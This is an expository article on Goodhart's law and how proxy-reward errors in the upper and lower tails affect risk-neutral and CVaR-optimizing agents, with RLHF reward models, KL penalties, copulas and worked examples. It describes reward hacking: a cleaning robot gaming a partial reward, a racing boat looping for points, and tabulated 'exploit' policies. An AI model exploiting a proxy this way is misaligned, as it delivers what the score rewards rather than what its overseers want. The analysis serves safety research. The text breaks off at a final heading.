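# Proxy error in the upper and lower tails, and what it means for risk-averse objectives

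## The proxy, the true objective and the tails in question

A proxy objective is a measurable score that an agent optimizes in place of what people want. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test results uses them as a proxy for learning, and a company that trains a language model against a learned rating of its answers uses the rating as a proxy for human approval. These scores are always somewhat wrong, and the errors matter more once an agent optimizes the score. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote its usual wording in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

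A risk-neutral agent maximizes its average score. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to bad results, often by maximizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of results. Engineers use it where a rare failure would be catastrophic. The textbook case assumes that the score is correct and only chance affects the results. When the score is wrong, the effect of risk aversion depends on where the errors are. A risk-averse agent may avoid large errors among very high scores because it gives those scores little weight. If the large errors are among the worst outcomes, the agent relies most on the score where it is least accurate.

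### Proxy, true objective and error

The notation comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The true objective, V, is the value that an outcome really has for the people the agent serves. The proxy, U, is the score the agent optimizes. The proxy error, X, is the difference between them:

U = V + X, or equivalently X = U − V.

X is positive when the score is too high for the outcome and negative when it is too low. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduces its subject with a simple example of a household robot. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1, so X is 0. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2, so X is −2. Given these two jobs, a robot that follows the score will clean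 the attic, even though cleaning the other two rooms is worth more to the owner.

An outcome here means one complete run, such as a drive across town or a finished answer to a question. A policy is the agent's rule for how to act in each situation. A single policy has many possible outcomes because the world, and often the policy itself, involves chance. Skalse and colleagues call the (discounted) sum of rewards along a run its return, and rank policies by their average return. That average is the policy's proxy mean when the return sums U, and its true mean when the return sums V.

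Subtracting V from U makes sense only if both are on the same scale, and learned scores have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every proxy score raises every X by 5 but changes no decision. To fix a scale, Gao and colleagues shifted each of their scores so that the untrained policy averaged 0, and they also adjusted the spread. Any claim that a proxy errs more at one end than at the other depends on a convention like this.

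For language models the proxy is usually a reward model, which developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. People then compare several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their preferences to score any answer. In the last stage, further training pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. V cannot be measured directly in this setting, because people cannot judge every answer. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, treated its output as V, and trained smaller reward models on that output to serve as U. This makes it possible to compute X, although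 the gold model is itself only a stand-in for people.

### How hard the agent optimizes

Developers rarely let the last stage of RLHF run free. They charge the model for moving away from the base policy, the policy as it stood before optimization. The charge is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The agent maximizes the mean of U minus β × D(π‖π₀), where π is the new policy and π₀ is the base policy. The hope behind this KL penalty is that the reward model is accurate enough on the kinds of answers π₀ gives that a policy close to π₀ will avoid bad outcomes.

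A KL penalty does little to discourage the new policy from doing something unusual occasionally, but much more to discourage it from doing so every time. Suppose the base policy gives some strange answer once in a million tries. When an answer's frequency rises from a tiny q to a small p, Kwa and colleagues approximate the resulting KL divergence as p log(p/q). Raising this answer's frequency to 1% therefore gives a divergence of 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Giving the strange answer every time gives log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which is 150 times as much.

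Best-of-N sampling optimizes the proxy without further training. The developer draws N candidate answers from the base policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues give its KL divergence from the base policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 6 nats for a thousand candidates and 10 for sixty thousand. This slow growth can understate how strongly a large N selects on U. With N at sixty thousand, the chosen answer has the highest U of all sixty thousand candidates, and whatever X contributed to that score was selected too.

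### Conditional value at risk

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tests risk-averse training on a betting game that shows what CVaR is for. The player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets in a row, winning each with probability 0.8. Staking everything every time gives the highest average, roughly 268 tokens, but the player ends with 1,024 tokens in about 26% of games and with nothing in the rest. A player who never bets keeps 16 tokens for certain. In the worst fifth of games, staking everything averages 0 tokens, so never betting has the higher CVaR at the 20% level, and modest bets can do better still. Tokens are what the player wants, so X is 0 throughout and risk aversion expresses only an attitude to luck.

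For the exact definition, let Z be the return of a run, with higher values better. The value at risk at level α, written VaR_α(Z), is the smallest z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. CVaR averages these cut-off points from the very bottom up to α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(Z) dx.

For a continuous distribution this equals the average return among runs at or below VaR_α(Z). Finance writers usually work with losses, so the bad tail is the upper one. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) used this convention in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, which introduced a practical method of optimizing the measure. Their confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% correspond to α of 10%, 5% and 1%.

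CVaR needs some care when outcomes are discrete. *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026) considers a position that loses nothing with probability 80%, loses 10 with probability 15% and loses 50 with probability 5%. At α = 10%, the worst tenth contains the whole 5% chance of losing 50, plus 5 of the 15 percentage points on which the loss is 10. As a return, the CVaR is −(0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 10)/0.10 = −30. Averaging over every run that loses 10 or more would cover 20% of the probability and give −20, which understates the tail loss. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) proves that the exact calculation is coherent for any distribution. In particular, the risk of two positions held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks, a property the cruder average can violate.

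CVaR also has a form that suits optimization better, which Liu and colleagues state for returns:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[(η − Z)₊] }.

The subscript plus means that negative values are replaced by zero. In Oliveira's example, the maximum is −30, as before, and it occurs at η = −10, where the formula gives −10 − 10 × (0.05 × 40) = −30. By comparison, η = 0 gives −40 and η = −50 gives −50. For simplicity, Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed a distribution without jumps, but *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes that the formula holds without that assumption.

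In this formula η is a threshold, and returns above it add nothing to the penalty term, however large they are. Mead and colleagues built a training method on this fact. They proved that an agent can find a CVaR-optimal policy by maximizing an ordinary average, provided it first reduces every return above a cap C to C, where C is the value at risk of the best policy.

CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if it may multiply no probability by more than 1/α, as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. At α = 10% the limit is a factor of ten. In the loss example, the adversary raises the 5% chance of losing 50 to 50%, puts the other 50% on losing 10, and gets −30 again. Because the adversary cannot change the score attached to an outcome, CVaR protects against misjudged probabilities but does not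 correct a misjudged score, which stays the same under every reweighting.

### Three tails

Risk aversion concerns the lower tail of one distribution and maximization the upper tail of another. Asking only which of the two is more distorted overlooks this difference and leaves out a third tail that also matters.

Under a fixed policy, chance produces a distribution of scores, and the outcome tails are the extreme results at either end. CVaR averages the lower outcome tail of the proxy. In the RLHF version by Liu and colleagues, which builds on earlier work by Chaudhary and co-authors, the randomness comes from sampling answers. For each prompt, the agent maximizes the average score over the worst-scoring fraction α of its own possible answers, after subtracting the KL penalty from each score. An answer's later effects in the world count in this average only to the extent that the reward model's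 score reflects them.

The selection tail is a matter of choice and not of luck. Line up all the policies the agent could adopt, order them by whatever summary score it uses, and look at the top of the list. Any maximizer picks from there, and that includes a maximizer of CVaR. It works out a cautious figure for each policy, then takes the policy with the highest cautious figure. Risk aversion changes the number by which the agent sorts its options. It does not stop the agent from searching for the option whose number is most flattering. (In best-of-N the two ideas touch, because the candidates are chance outcomes of the base policy and, a moment later, the options among which the developer selects. The upper outcome tail of the base policy becomes the selection tail.)

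Disasters lie in the lower tail of V. This tail coincides with the lower outcome tail of the proxy only if disasters also receive very low proxy scores. Otherwise, an agent can improve its lowest-scoring tenth of runs while overlooking disastrous runs that score in the middle of the range.

### When the result is certain

The two kinds of agent differ only when outcomes are uncertain. *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2025) lists two relevant axioms for measures of risk. Under "constant fidelity", the risk of a certain loss equals that loss. Under "aversity", the risk of any uncertain loss is strictly greater than its mean. In terms of returns, this means that for any α below 100%, CVaR equals the mean if a policy always gets the same score and is below the mean otherwise.

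Suppose the policy with the highest mean proxy score always scores c, so its CVaR is also c. Every other policy has a mean of at most c, and a policy's CVaR is never higher than its mean, so no other policy has a CVaR above c. The risk-averse agent therefore chooses the same policy as the risk-neutral one, whatever α it uses. If every available policy's score is certain, the two agents agree on the entire ranking.

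This matters because exploits can be low-risk. Skalse and colleagues describe a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. If such a loop earns the same reward on every lap, its lower tail is as good as its mean, so risk aversion gives an agent no reason to leave it. Risk aversion even favours the loop over an intended policy that has the same average reward but sometimes scores badly.

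### Six policies

In this invented example, an agent can choose among six policies, and α is 10%. The table gives each outcome as proxy score/true value, so "9/−200" means a proxy score of 9 and a true value of −200.

| Policy | Outcomes (proxy/true) | Proxy mean | Proxy CVaR | True mean | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90%: 10/10; 10%: −20/−20 | 7 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Rare exploit | 1%: 5,000/−2,000; 89%: 10/10; 10%: −20/−20 | 56.9 | −20 | −13.1 | −218 |
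| Reliable exploit | always 30/−50 | 30 | 30 | −50 | −50 |
| Careful | always 6/6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Missed catastrophe | 95%: 9/9; 5%: 9/−200 | 9 | 9 | −1.45 | −95.5 |
| False alarm | 90%: 12/12; 10%: −30/12 | 7.8 | −30 | 12 | 12 |

The proxy scores the ordinary and careful policies correctly but makes a different kind of error on each of the other four. A rare exploit occasionally gets a huge undeserved score, here with an X of 7,000 in one run out of a hundred. A reliable exploit gets an undeserved score almost every time, here with an X of 80 in every run. A missed catastrophe is a disastrous outcome that gets an ordinary or high score. A false alarm is an acceptable outcome that gets a very low score, and it is the only one of the four errors where X is negative.

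What the agent ends up doing depends on which of these policies it can find.

| Policies on offer | Highest proxy mean (its true mean) | Highest proxy CVaR (its true mean) |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Rare exploit (−13.1) | Reliable exploit (−50) |
| All but the rare exploit | Reliable exploit (−50) | Reliable exploit (−50) |
| All but the reliable exploit | Rare exploit (−13.1) | Missed catastrophe (−1.45) |
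| All but the two exploits | Missed catastrophe (−1.45) | Missed catastrophe (−1.45) |
| Ordinary, rare exploit, careful, false alarm | Rare exploit (−13.1) | Careful (6) |
| Ordinary, careful, false alarm | False alarm (12) | Careful (6) |

With all six policies available, the risk-averse agent does worse on average than the risk-neutral one. It rejects the rare exploit, whose worst tenth of runs looks no better than the ordinary policy's, and chooses the reliable exploit, which has no bad runs by its own score. Without the reliable exploit and the missed catastrophe, the risk-averse agent does better. The rare exploit's jackpot of 5,000 falls outside its worst tenth of runs, so the careful policy wins with 6, while the risk-neutral agent still chooses the jackpot. The capping method also favors the careful policy. The best CVaR policy in that set has a value at risk of 6, so the jackpot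 counts as 6, and the rare exploit's capped average drops to 3.4, against 6 for the careful policy. Once the rare exploit is removed too, risk aversion leads to a worse choice. The agent rejects the policy with the false alarm, which is worth 12 to people in every run, because a tenth of its runs score −30.

CVaR ignores the rare exploit's occasional very high proxy reward, but it does not penalize the policy for it. The rare exploit and the ordinary policy both have a proxy CVaR of −20, so an agent choosing between only those two would be indifferent. If the exploit's bottom tenth were slightly better, the agent would prefer it, even though its true CVaR is −218. CVaR protects against the exploit only by removing the incentive to choose it, which works only if some other policy has a better lower tail.

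Which exploit is worse also depends on whether we compare them by true mean or true CVaR. The reliable exploit has the worse true mean (−50, against −13.1 for the rare exploit), but the rare exploit has the worse true CVaR, because its worst tenth of outcomes averages −218. People who are averse to disaster might prefer the steady harm to a 1% chance of −2,000, and for them the cautious agent's mistake would be the less bad of the two. The false-alarm policy is best by both measures. A risk-neutral and a risk-averse agent would both choose it if they optimized V, so none of the harm in the example comes from the attitude to risk as such.

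A KL penalty mainly discourages the reliable exploit, whereas CVaR removes the incentive for the rare one and leaves the reliable one alone. Suppose the ordinary policy is the base policy and produces each exploit's winning outcome about once in a million runs. The reliable exploit then raises the proxy mean by 23 points and adds 13.8 nats of divergence, so it stops being worthwhile once β exceeds about 1.7. The rare exploit raises the mean by 49.9 points and adds less than a tenth of a nat, so it stays attractive until β reaches several hundred. Kwa and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in a toy model where an AI can adjust the true quality of its answers and the frequency and severity of its exploits. With the divergence fixed, a higher proxy score requires more severe exploits, and the AI must compensate by lowering either their frequency or the quality of everything else. They argue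 that once the score is large, the AI does better by lowering quality.

The numbers are made up, and a different set could lead to a different conclusion. It is an empirical question how common each kind of error is among the policies a real agent can reach.

### What it means for a proxy to diverge most

The example also shows that "where does the proxy diverge most?" can be read in more than one way. It can mean the average error among outcomes with a given score u, E[X | U = u], which matters to anyone who sees only scores and wants to know how far to trust them. It can also mean the average error among outcomes with a given true value v, E[X | V = v], which is relevant to whether disastrous outcomes receive low scores.

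The answers can point to different ends of the scale. Under the missed-catastrophe policy, every run scores 9, and the average error at that score is 5% of 209, or 10.45, a moderate overestimate. When the same runs are sorted by true value, the error is 0 at V = 9 and 209 at V = −200, so all of it is at the bottom. The false-alarm policy shows the reverse. When its runs are sorted by score, the error is −42 at the bottom and 0 at the top. All of its runs have a true value of 12, so sorting by true value shows only the average error of −4.2. An auditor who reads a system's lowest-scoring outputs will therefore find the false alarms but not the missed catastrophes, which have ordinary scores.

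The two readings can disagree through chance alone. If X is pure noise, independent of V, its average is the same at every true value, so by that reading neither tail is worse. Yet outcomes with high scores still tend to have errors that raised their scores. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional Goodhart.

Under the remaining reading, only the order of the policies matters, not the size of the error, so U and V don't need a common scale. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy return while lowering the average true return. The cleaning robot that is rewarded only for the attic has a hackable proxy. If it were rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms would produce such a reversal. The six policies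 form fifteen pairs, and the proxy mean and the true mean rank eleven of them in opposite order. All eleven pairs include an exploit or the missed catastrophe, which are the three policies with the highest proxy means. The proxy mean ranks the other three policies correctly.

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, though, and nearly every proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy and a true objective can avoid every reversal only if one of them is constant. Finding out which tail is worse requires counting reversals, or measuring rank agreement, separately among the high scorers and the low scorers. The result can differ from what the average errors suggest. For example, a proxy that adds a thousand points to each of its top outcomes has a large error there but still ranks them correctly.

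## Why tails come apart, and whether they do so equally at both ends

A proxy that tracks the true objective well across ordinary outcomes usually ranks extreme outcomes less reliably, even if its errors are no larger there. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, is the best-known explanation. Lewis points out that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the best, and that the richest people tend to be clever but not the cleverest. Similarly, NBA basketball players average 6′7″, yet many thousands of taller American men do not play in the league.

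One possible reason is that more isn't always better. Very tall players may lose agility, for instance. Lewis thinks such drawbacks are common but doubts they explain every case, so he offers an explanation that doesn't need them. Suppose wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, and both follow a normal distribution. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, roughly 500 are 3 above. Ten people are too few to expect an outlier in conscientiousness, so most of them will be close to average in it. Among the 500, about eleven should be at least 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5 or more, compared with about 4 for a typical member of the ten. The ten are still richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the larger group.

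On a scatter plot, two correlated normal variables fill an ellipse. Because its ends are rounded, the rightmost point and the highest point are in different places, so the highest-scoring outcome is usually not the best one. Lewis writes about the right-hand end, but the other end has the same shape, so the lowest-scoring outcome is usually not the worst one.

Commenters on *Why the tails come apart* worked out how often the extremes coincide. For two draws from a normal pair with correlation r, the same draw is higher on both variables with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is about 85% at r = 0.89. The agreement weakens with more draws. One commenter, Gwern, cites a 1960 proof that the two maxima become independent as the sample grows, so for any r below 1, the chance that the top scorer is also truly the best falls toward zero. When r is positive, this chance falls much more slowly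 than 1/n, the chance of picking the best of n draws at random. The top scorer can also be very good without being the best, and Lewis still advises betting on the highest estimate.

### Regressional Goodhart with normal errors

Manheim and Garrabrant treat the coming apart of tails as another name for regressional Goodhart, and argue that no inexact measure can avoid it. In their model X is normal noise, independent of V. Let V, like X, be normal, and let both have mean zero. The joint density of a true value v and a score u is then proportional to

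exp(−v²/(2 var(V)) − (u − v)²/(2 var(X))).

For a fixed score u, completing the square in v gives another normal distribution, whose mean is

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)).

If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, the multiplier is 4/5. An outcome that scores 5 is worth 4 on average, so its expected error is +1. An outcome that scores −5 is worth −4 on average, with an expected error of −1. The gap has the same size at both ends but the opposite meaning. High scores promise more than people will get, while low scores exaggerate the harm. (If V averages m instead of zero, the expected value is m + 0.8 × (u − m), and the error changes sign at m.)

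A maximizer facing this kind of error should expect less true value than the score suggests, but it will still choose well because expected true value rises steadily with the score. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier blog post by Garrabrant, calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of his four types and recommends picking the option with the highest proxy anyway. That conclusion fails for some non-normal errors.

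*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this effect isn't Goodhart's law. If a seven-foot player is better on average than a six-foot-three one, height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the very tall. The post concedes that the correlation usually falls within a narrow range. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the correlation between U and V is 0.89 over all outcomes, but 0.60 among both the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest, so neither tail is worse for an agent with this proxy. The correlation is lower in the tails because the noise is the same throughout, but outcomes within either group differ less in true value, so noise accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

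### Noisy measurements and smoothed predictions

Adding noise to the true value is only one way to get an imperfect score. For studies of pollution and other exposures, *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* distinguishes classical error, in which the measured value scatters around the true one, from Berkson error, in which the true value scatters around the measured one. In the workplace examples in *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, measuring each worker's exposure with a device produces classical error, whereas assigning one figure to a whole group produces Berkson error, because individuals differ from their group's figure.

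Proxies can have either kind of error:

- In a noisy measurement, U = V + noise, and the noise averages zero at every true value.
- In a smoothed prediction, V = U + noise, and the noise averages zero at every score.

An ideal least-squares predictor minimizes its average squared error by giving each outcome the average true value of all the outcomes it cannot tell apart. Outcomes that score 5 are therefore worth 5 on average. A real reward model can only approximate this because it learns from comparisons and limited data. Even a well-calibrated model is calibrated only for the sort of answers in its training set.

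The errors of the two kinds of proxy occur in different places. In the table, all distributions are normal, V again has a standard deviation of 2, the noisy measurement's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the smoothed prediction explains 80% of the variance of V.

| Proxy | Average X at score 5 | Average X at score −5 | Average X at true value 5 | Average X at true value −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
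| Noisy measurement | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed prediction | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The last column matters most to anyone worried about disasters. The smoothed prediction gives an outcome truly worth −5 an average score of −4, so bad outcomes look milder than they are. This happens even though the predictor is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the outcomes given any particular score have an average true value equal to that score.

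The difference carries over to CVaR. For a normal distribution with mean zero, CVaR at the 5% level is −2.063 times the standard deviation:

| Quantity | Standard deviation | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | −4.13 |
| Noisy measurement | 2.24 | −4.61 |
| Smoothed prediction | 1.79 | −3.69 |

The noisy measurement therefore overstates the risk and the smoothed prediction understates it, even though both can come from the same instrument. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests estimating the true value by computing the expected goal for each proxy value, which here means multiplying every noisy reading by 0.8. Each corrected score is then right on average, but the CVaR goes from −4.61 to −3.69, from too pessimistic to too optimistic. No single multiplier gets both the individual scores and the CVaR right. Multiplying by 0.894 would reproduce the true CVaR, but an outcome that scored 5 would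 then get 4.47, although such outcomes are worth 4 on average.

Many proxies have both kinds of error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* estimated that the error in its measure of fine particles was 43% classical and 57% Berkson. If these were shares of the variance of additive normal errors, the proxy would vary less than the truth, and its CVaR would understate the risk. As a check, the study also tried a split of 55% classical and 45% Berkson. With that split the CVaR would overstate the risk, so a modest change in assumptions can reverse the direction of the error.

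### Why noise lowers CVaR and smoothing raises it

The result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Adding noise that averages zero to a quantity produces a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outward and leaves the mean where it was. Undoing this is a mean-preserving contraction. According to *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints* (2026), which takes the idea from Rothschild and Stiglitz's work of 1970, every risk-averse agent prefers the contraction. It names law-invariant coherent risk measures among those that respect this preference, and CVaR is one of them, as *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (2020) notes. (A law-invariant measure depends only on the probabilities of the returns.)

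The threshold formula for CVaR, which maximizes η − (1/α) × E[(η − Z)₊] over η, gives a short proof that noise cannot raise CVaR. For a fixed η, the shortfall (η − z)₊ is a convex function of z, because it is zero above the threshold and linear below it. By Jensen's inequality, the average shortfall of several noisy readings of an outcome is at least the shortfall of the outcome itself. Noise therefore cannot reduce the penalty at any threshold, so the maximum over all thresholds cannot rise. The same argument with U and V exchanged shows that the CVaR of a smoothed prediction cannot be lower than the true one. *On the extension property of dilatation monotone risk measures* (2020) calls this property dilatation monotonicity, meaning that replacing a payoff by its conditional expectation never raises the measured risk. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) proves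 the corresponding result for tail integrals of distributions that need not have a finite mean.

The size of the effect depends on α and on what the proxy can distinguish. The ordinary policy in the six-policy example scores −20 in a tenth of its runs and 10 in the rest. Suppose a gauge reads −25 or −15 with equal probability whenever the true value is −20. At α = 10%, the CVaR stays at −20 because the errors cancel within the worst tenth. At α = 5%, it falls to −25. Suppose instead that the proxy is a predictor that can distinguish between policies but not between good and bad runs of the same policy. Its best prediction for every run of this policy is 7, the correct average. The proxy's CVaR is then 7 at every α and does not reflect the 10% chance of −20.

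Neither kind of error changes a policy's mean proxy score if the noise averages to zero within that policy. A risk-neutral agent that knows each mean exactly would therefore rank the policies correctly, and only the risk-averse agent would misrank them. An agent that estimates the means from a few runs also faces the optimizer's curse.

It is tempting to conclude that noisy measurements make an agent too cautious. This depends on whether the noise affects every option. Suppose one job is worth 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a steady job is always worth 6.1. At the 5% level the figures are:

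| What the agent uses | CVaR of the varied job | CVaR of the steady job | Job with the higher CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.87 | 6.10 | Steady |
| Noisy measurement of both | 5.39 | 4.04 | Varied |
| Noisy measurement of the varied job only | 5.39 | 6.10 | Steady |
| Smoothed prediction | 6.31 | 6.10 | Varied |

Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the steady job's CVaR by 2.06 but the varied job's by less than 0.5, because the noise adds to a job's variance rather than to its standard deviation. Equal noise on both jobs therefore removes much of the steady job's advantage. The agent overestimates the risk of both jobs and still takes the one with the worse lower tail. The agent is too cautious when only the varied job has noise. It would then turn that job down for a steady one worth 5.5, even though the varied job's true CVaR is 5.87.

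### Measuring agreement at each end

So far both tails have been equally unreliable, because a normal pair is symmetrical. Other pairs are not, and tail dependence measures the difference. *Boosting Distributional Copula Regression* (2022) defines it separately for each end. Written for a proxy and a true objective, the lower and upper coefficients are

λ_L = limit as q → 0 of P(V is in its lowest fraction q, given that U is in its lowest fraction q),

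λ_U = limit as q → 0 of P(V is in its highest fraction q, given that U is in its highest fraction q).

A value of 1 means that the extremes coincide completely in the limit, and 0 means that the overlap disappears. Exchanging U and V does not change the value, because both conditions have the same probability q. False alarms and overlooked bad outcomes are therefore equally common at a matched threshold. For example, if 30% of the lowest-scoring twentieth of outcomes are not truly in the worst twentieth, then 30% of the worst twentieth are missing from the lowest-scoring twentieth.

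A normal pair with correlation below 1 has a coefficient of 0 at both ends, which is Lewis's point in its limiting form. To get different behaviour at the two ends, statisticians use other copulas. A copula describes how two variables' ranks go together and ignores the units in which either is measured. Let C(a, b) be the probability that an outcome is in the lowest fraction a by score and also in the lowest fraction b by true value. The Clayton copula is

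C(a, b) = (a^(−θ) + b^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ),

where a larger θ means closer agreement. Setting both fractions to q and dividing by q gives (2 − q^θ)^(−1/θ), which tends to 2^(−1/θ) as q shrinks. This is λ_L, and λ_U is 0. *Involving copula functions in Conditional Tail Expectation* (2012) recommends the Clayton copula for outcomes that are likely to be low together. The Gumbel copula,

C(a, b) = exp(−[(−log a)^θ + (−log b)^θ]^(1/θ)),

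behaves the other way round, with λ_L = 0 and λ_U = 2 − 2^(1/θ).

*Efficient Bayesian estimation for flexible panel models for multivariate outcomes* (2017) compares such copulas by Kendall's tau, a measure of overall agreement. Tau is the share of random pairs that two variables put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It equals θ/(θ + 2) for Clayton and 1 − 1/θ for Gumbel, so both have a tau of 0.5 at θ = 2. Two jointly normal variables have the same tau when their correlation is 0.71. The table gives the chance that an outcome's true value is extreme, given that its score is equally extreme.

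| Copula (tau = 0.5 for each) | Bottom 5% | Bottom 1% | λ_L | Top 5% | Top 1% | λ_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 27% | 0 | 40% | 27% | 0 |
| Clayton, θ = 2 | 71% | 71% | 0.71 | 14% | 3% | 0 |
| Gumbel, θ = 2 | 29% | 15% | 0 | 60% | 59% | 0.59 |

Each of these three proxies puts 75% of random pairs of outcomes in the right order. Yet the Clayton proxy is good at finding the worst outcomes and nearly useless for picking the best, while the Gumbel proxy is much better at the top than at the bottom. We therefore cannot tell from overall correlation which end is worse. *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores* (2025), a study of breast cancer, tries Clayton and Gumbel copulas alongside two symmetrical ones because two risk scores may also agree mainly about low values or mainly about high ones.

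The coefficients describe the limit as the tail shrinks toward zero, but an agent that maximizes CVaR at 5% is concerned with the whole worst 5% of outcomes. The normal pair has a λ_L of 0, yet 40% of the outcomes in its lowest-scoring 5% are also in the worst 5% by true value. The coefficients also depend only on ranks, so they ignore the size of errors. A proxy could rank every disaster correctly, with a λ_L of 1, and still get CVaR badly wrong by giving a score of −20 to an outcome worth −2,000.

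### Do disasters look bad on every measure?

We have an intuitive reason to expect proxies for human welfare to resemble the Clayton copula. People may disagree about which of two good lives is better, but someone who is starving does badly in health, mood and income alike. If real disasters are bad in every respect, even a crude proxy should give them low scores.

Financial markets offer some support. A commenter on Lewis's essay, Cyan, points out that different sectors of the economy perform largely independently in ordinary times but collapse together in a crisis. Cyan attributes this to the financial sector, which connects most lenders and borrowers, so trouble there reaches all of them. The intuition therefore holds only if whatever causes the disaster also damages what the proxy measures. For the cleaning robot whose reward counts only the attic, a fire that destroys the whole house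 would lower the score, but a flood in the kitchen would not.

Another comment on the essay suggests why the condition may often fail. Success as an entrepreneur may take intelligence, health, luck and social skill, and a serious lack of any one of them can prevent it. As an extreme version, suppose that V depends only on the weakest of four independent factors and that the proxy measures just one of them. A score in the lowest 1.2% then guarantees an outcome among the worst 5%. But the three unmeasured factors cause most of the worst outcomes, and 38% of the outcomes in the worst 5% have proxy scores above the median. That share is 7.6% for the Gumbel proxy, 2.5% for the normal one and 0.4% for the Clayton one.

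Tail dependence is a poor indicator of this problem. In the four-factor example, λ_L is 0.25 and λ_U is 0, which suggests that the proxy is more reliable at the bottom. But disasters often score above the median on the proxy, whereas none of the best 5% of outcomes scores below it, because a high V requires all four factors to be fairly good. The example exaggerates the danger if strength in one aspect of people's welfare can make up for failure in another.

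A disaster can also go unnoticed because the instrument measuring it fails under those conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for. If an agent's score depends only on measured wind speed, the most destructive storms may score no worse than ordinary gales, even though they harm everyone they reach.

Catastrophes that a proxy misses can be too rare to have much effect on an overall measure of its accuracy and still dominate the lower tail. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, except that one in a thousand is a disaster worth −200. A proxy scores every other outcome exactly right but gives the disasters ordinary scores. It still puts about 99.9% of random pairs in the right order, but its CVaR at 5% is −4.13, while the true figure is −8.06. A developer who checked 500 randomly chosen outcomes would have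 about a 61% chance of seeing no disasters.

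## Heavy-tailed error above and below

With normal, independent errors, a higher score means a higher expected true value, however extreme the score. This may not hold for errors with other distributions, depending on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger.

A quantity X has a heavy upper tail if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every s above 0. Power laws such as P(X > x) = 1/x³, lognormal distributions and Student's t all meet this condition. Tails that don't meet it, such as those of normal and exponential distributions, are called light. X has a heavy lower tail if −X has a heavy upper tail.

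Strictly speaking, a reward model's scores cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a model with a limited context has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. They treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range.

### Why one large term explains an extreme sum

Suppose two independent quantities each exceed x with probability 1/x³. Their sum will exceed 100 if either one exceeds 100 by itself, which has a probability of about two in a million, or if both exceed 50, which has a probability of about one in 16 billion. A single large term is therefore about 31,000 times as likely as two moderate ones. By contrast, if two independent standard normal variables add up to 10, an even split of 5 and 5 is e²⁵, or about 70 billion, times as likely as 10 and 0. Exponential variables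 are the boundary between these cases, with every split equally likely.

A distribution is subexponential if the sum of two independent draws is twice as likely as a single draw to exceed a threshold, in the limit as the threshold grows. This condition is slightly stricter than being heavy-tailed, but the common heavy-tailed distributions satisfy it.

A proxy score is also a sum, V + X. An extreme score probably comes from whichever term has the heavier tail in that direction.

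### A high average score for almost no divergence

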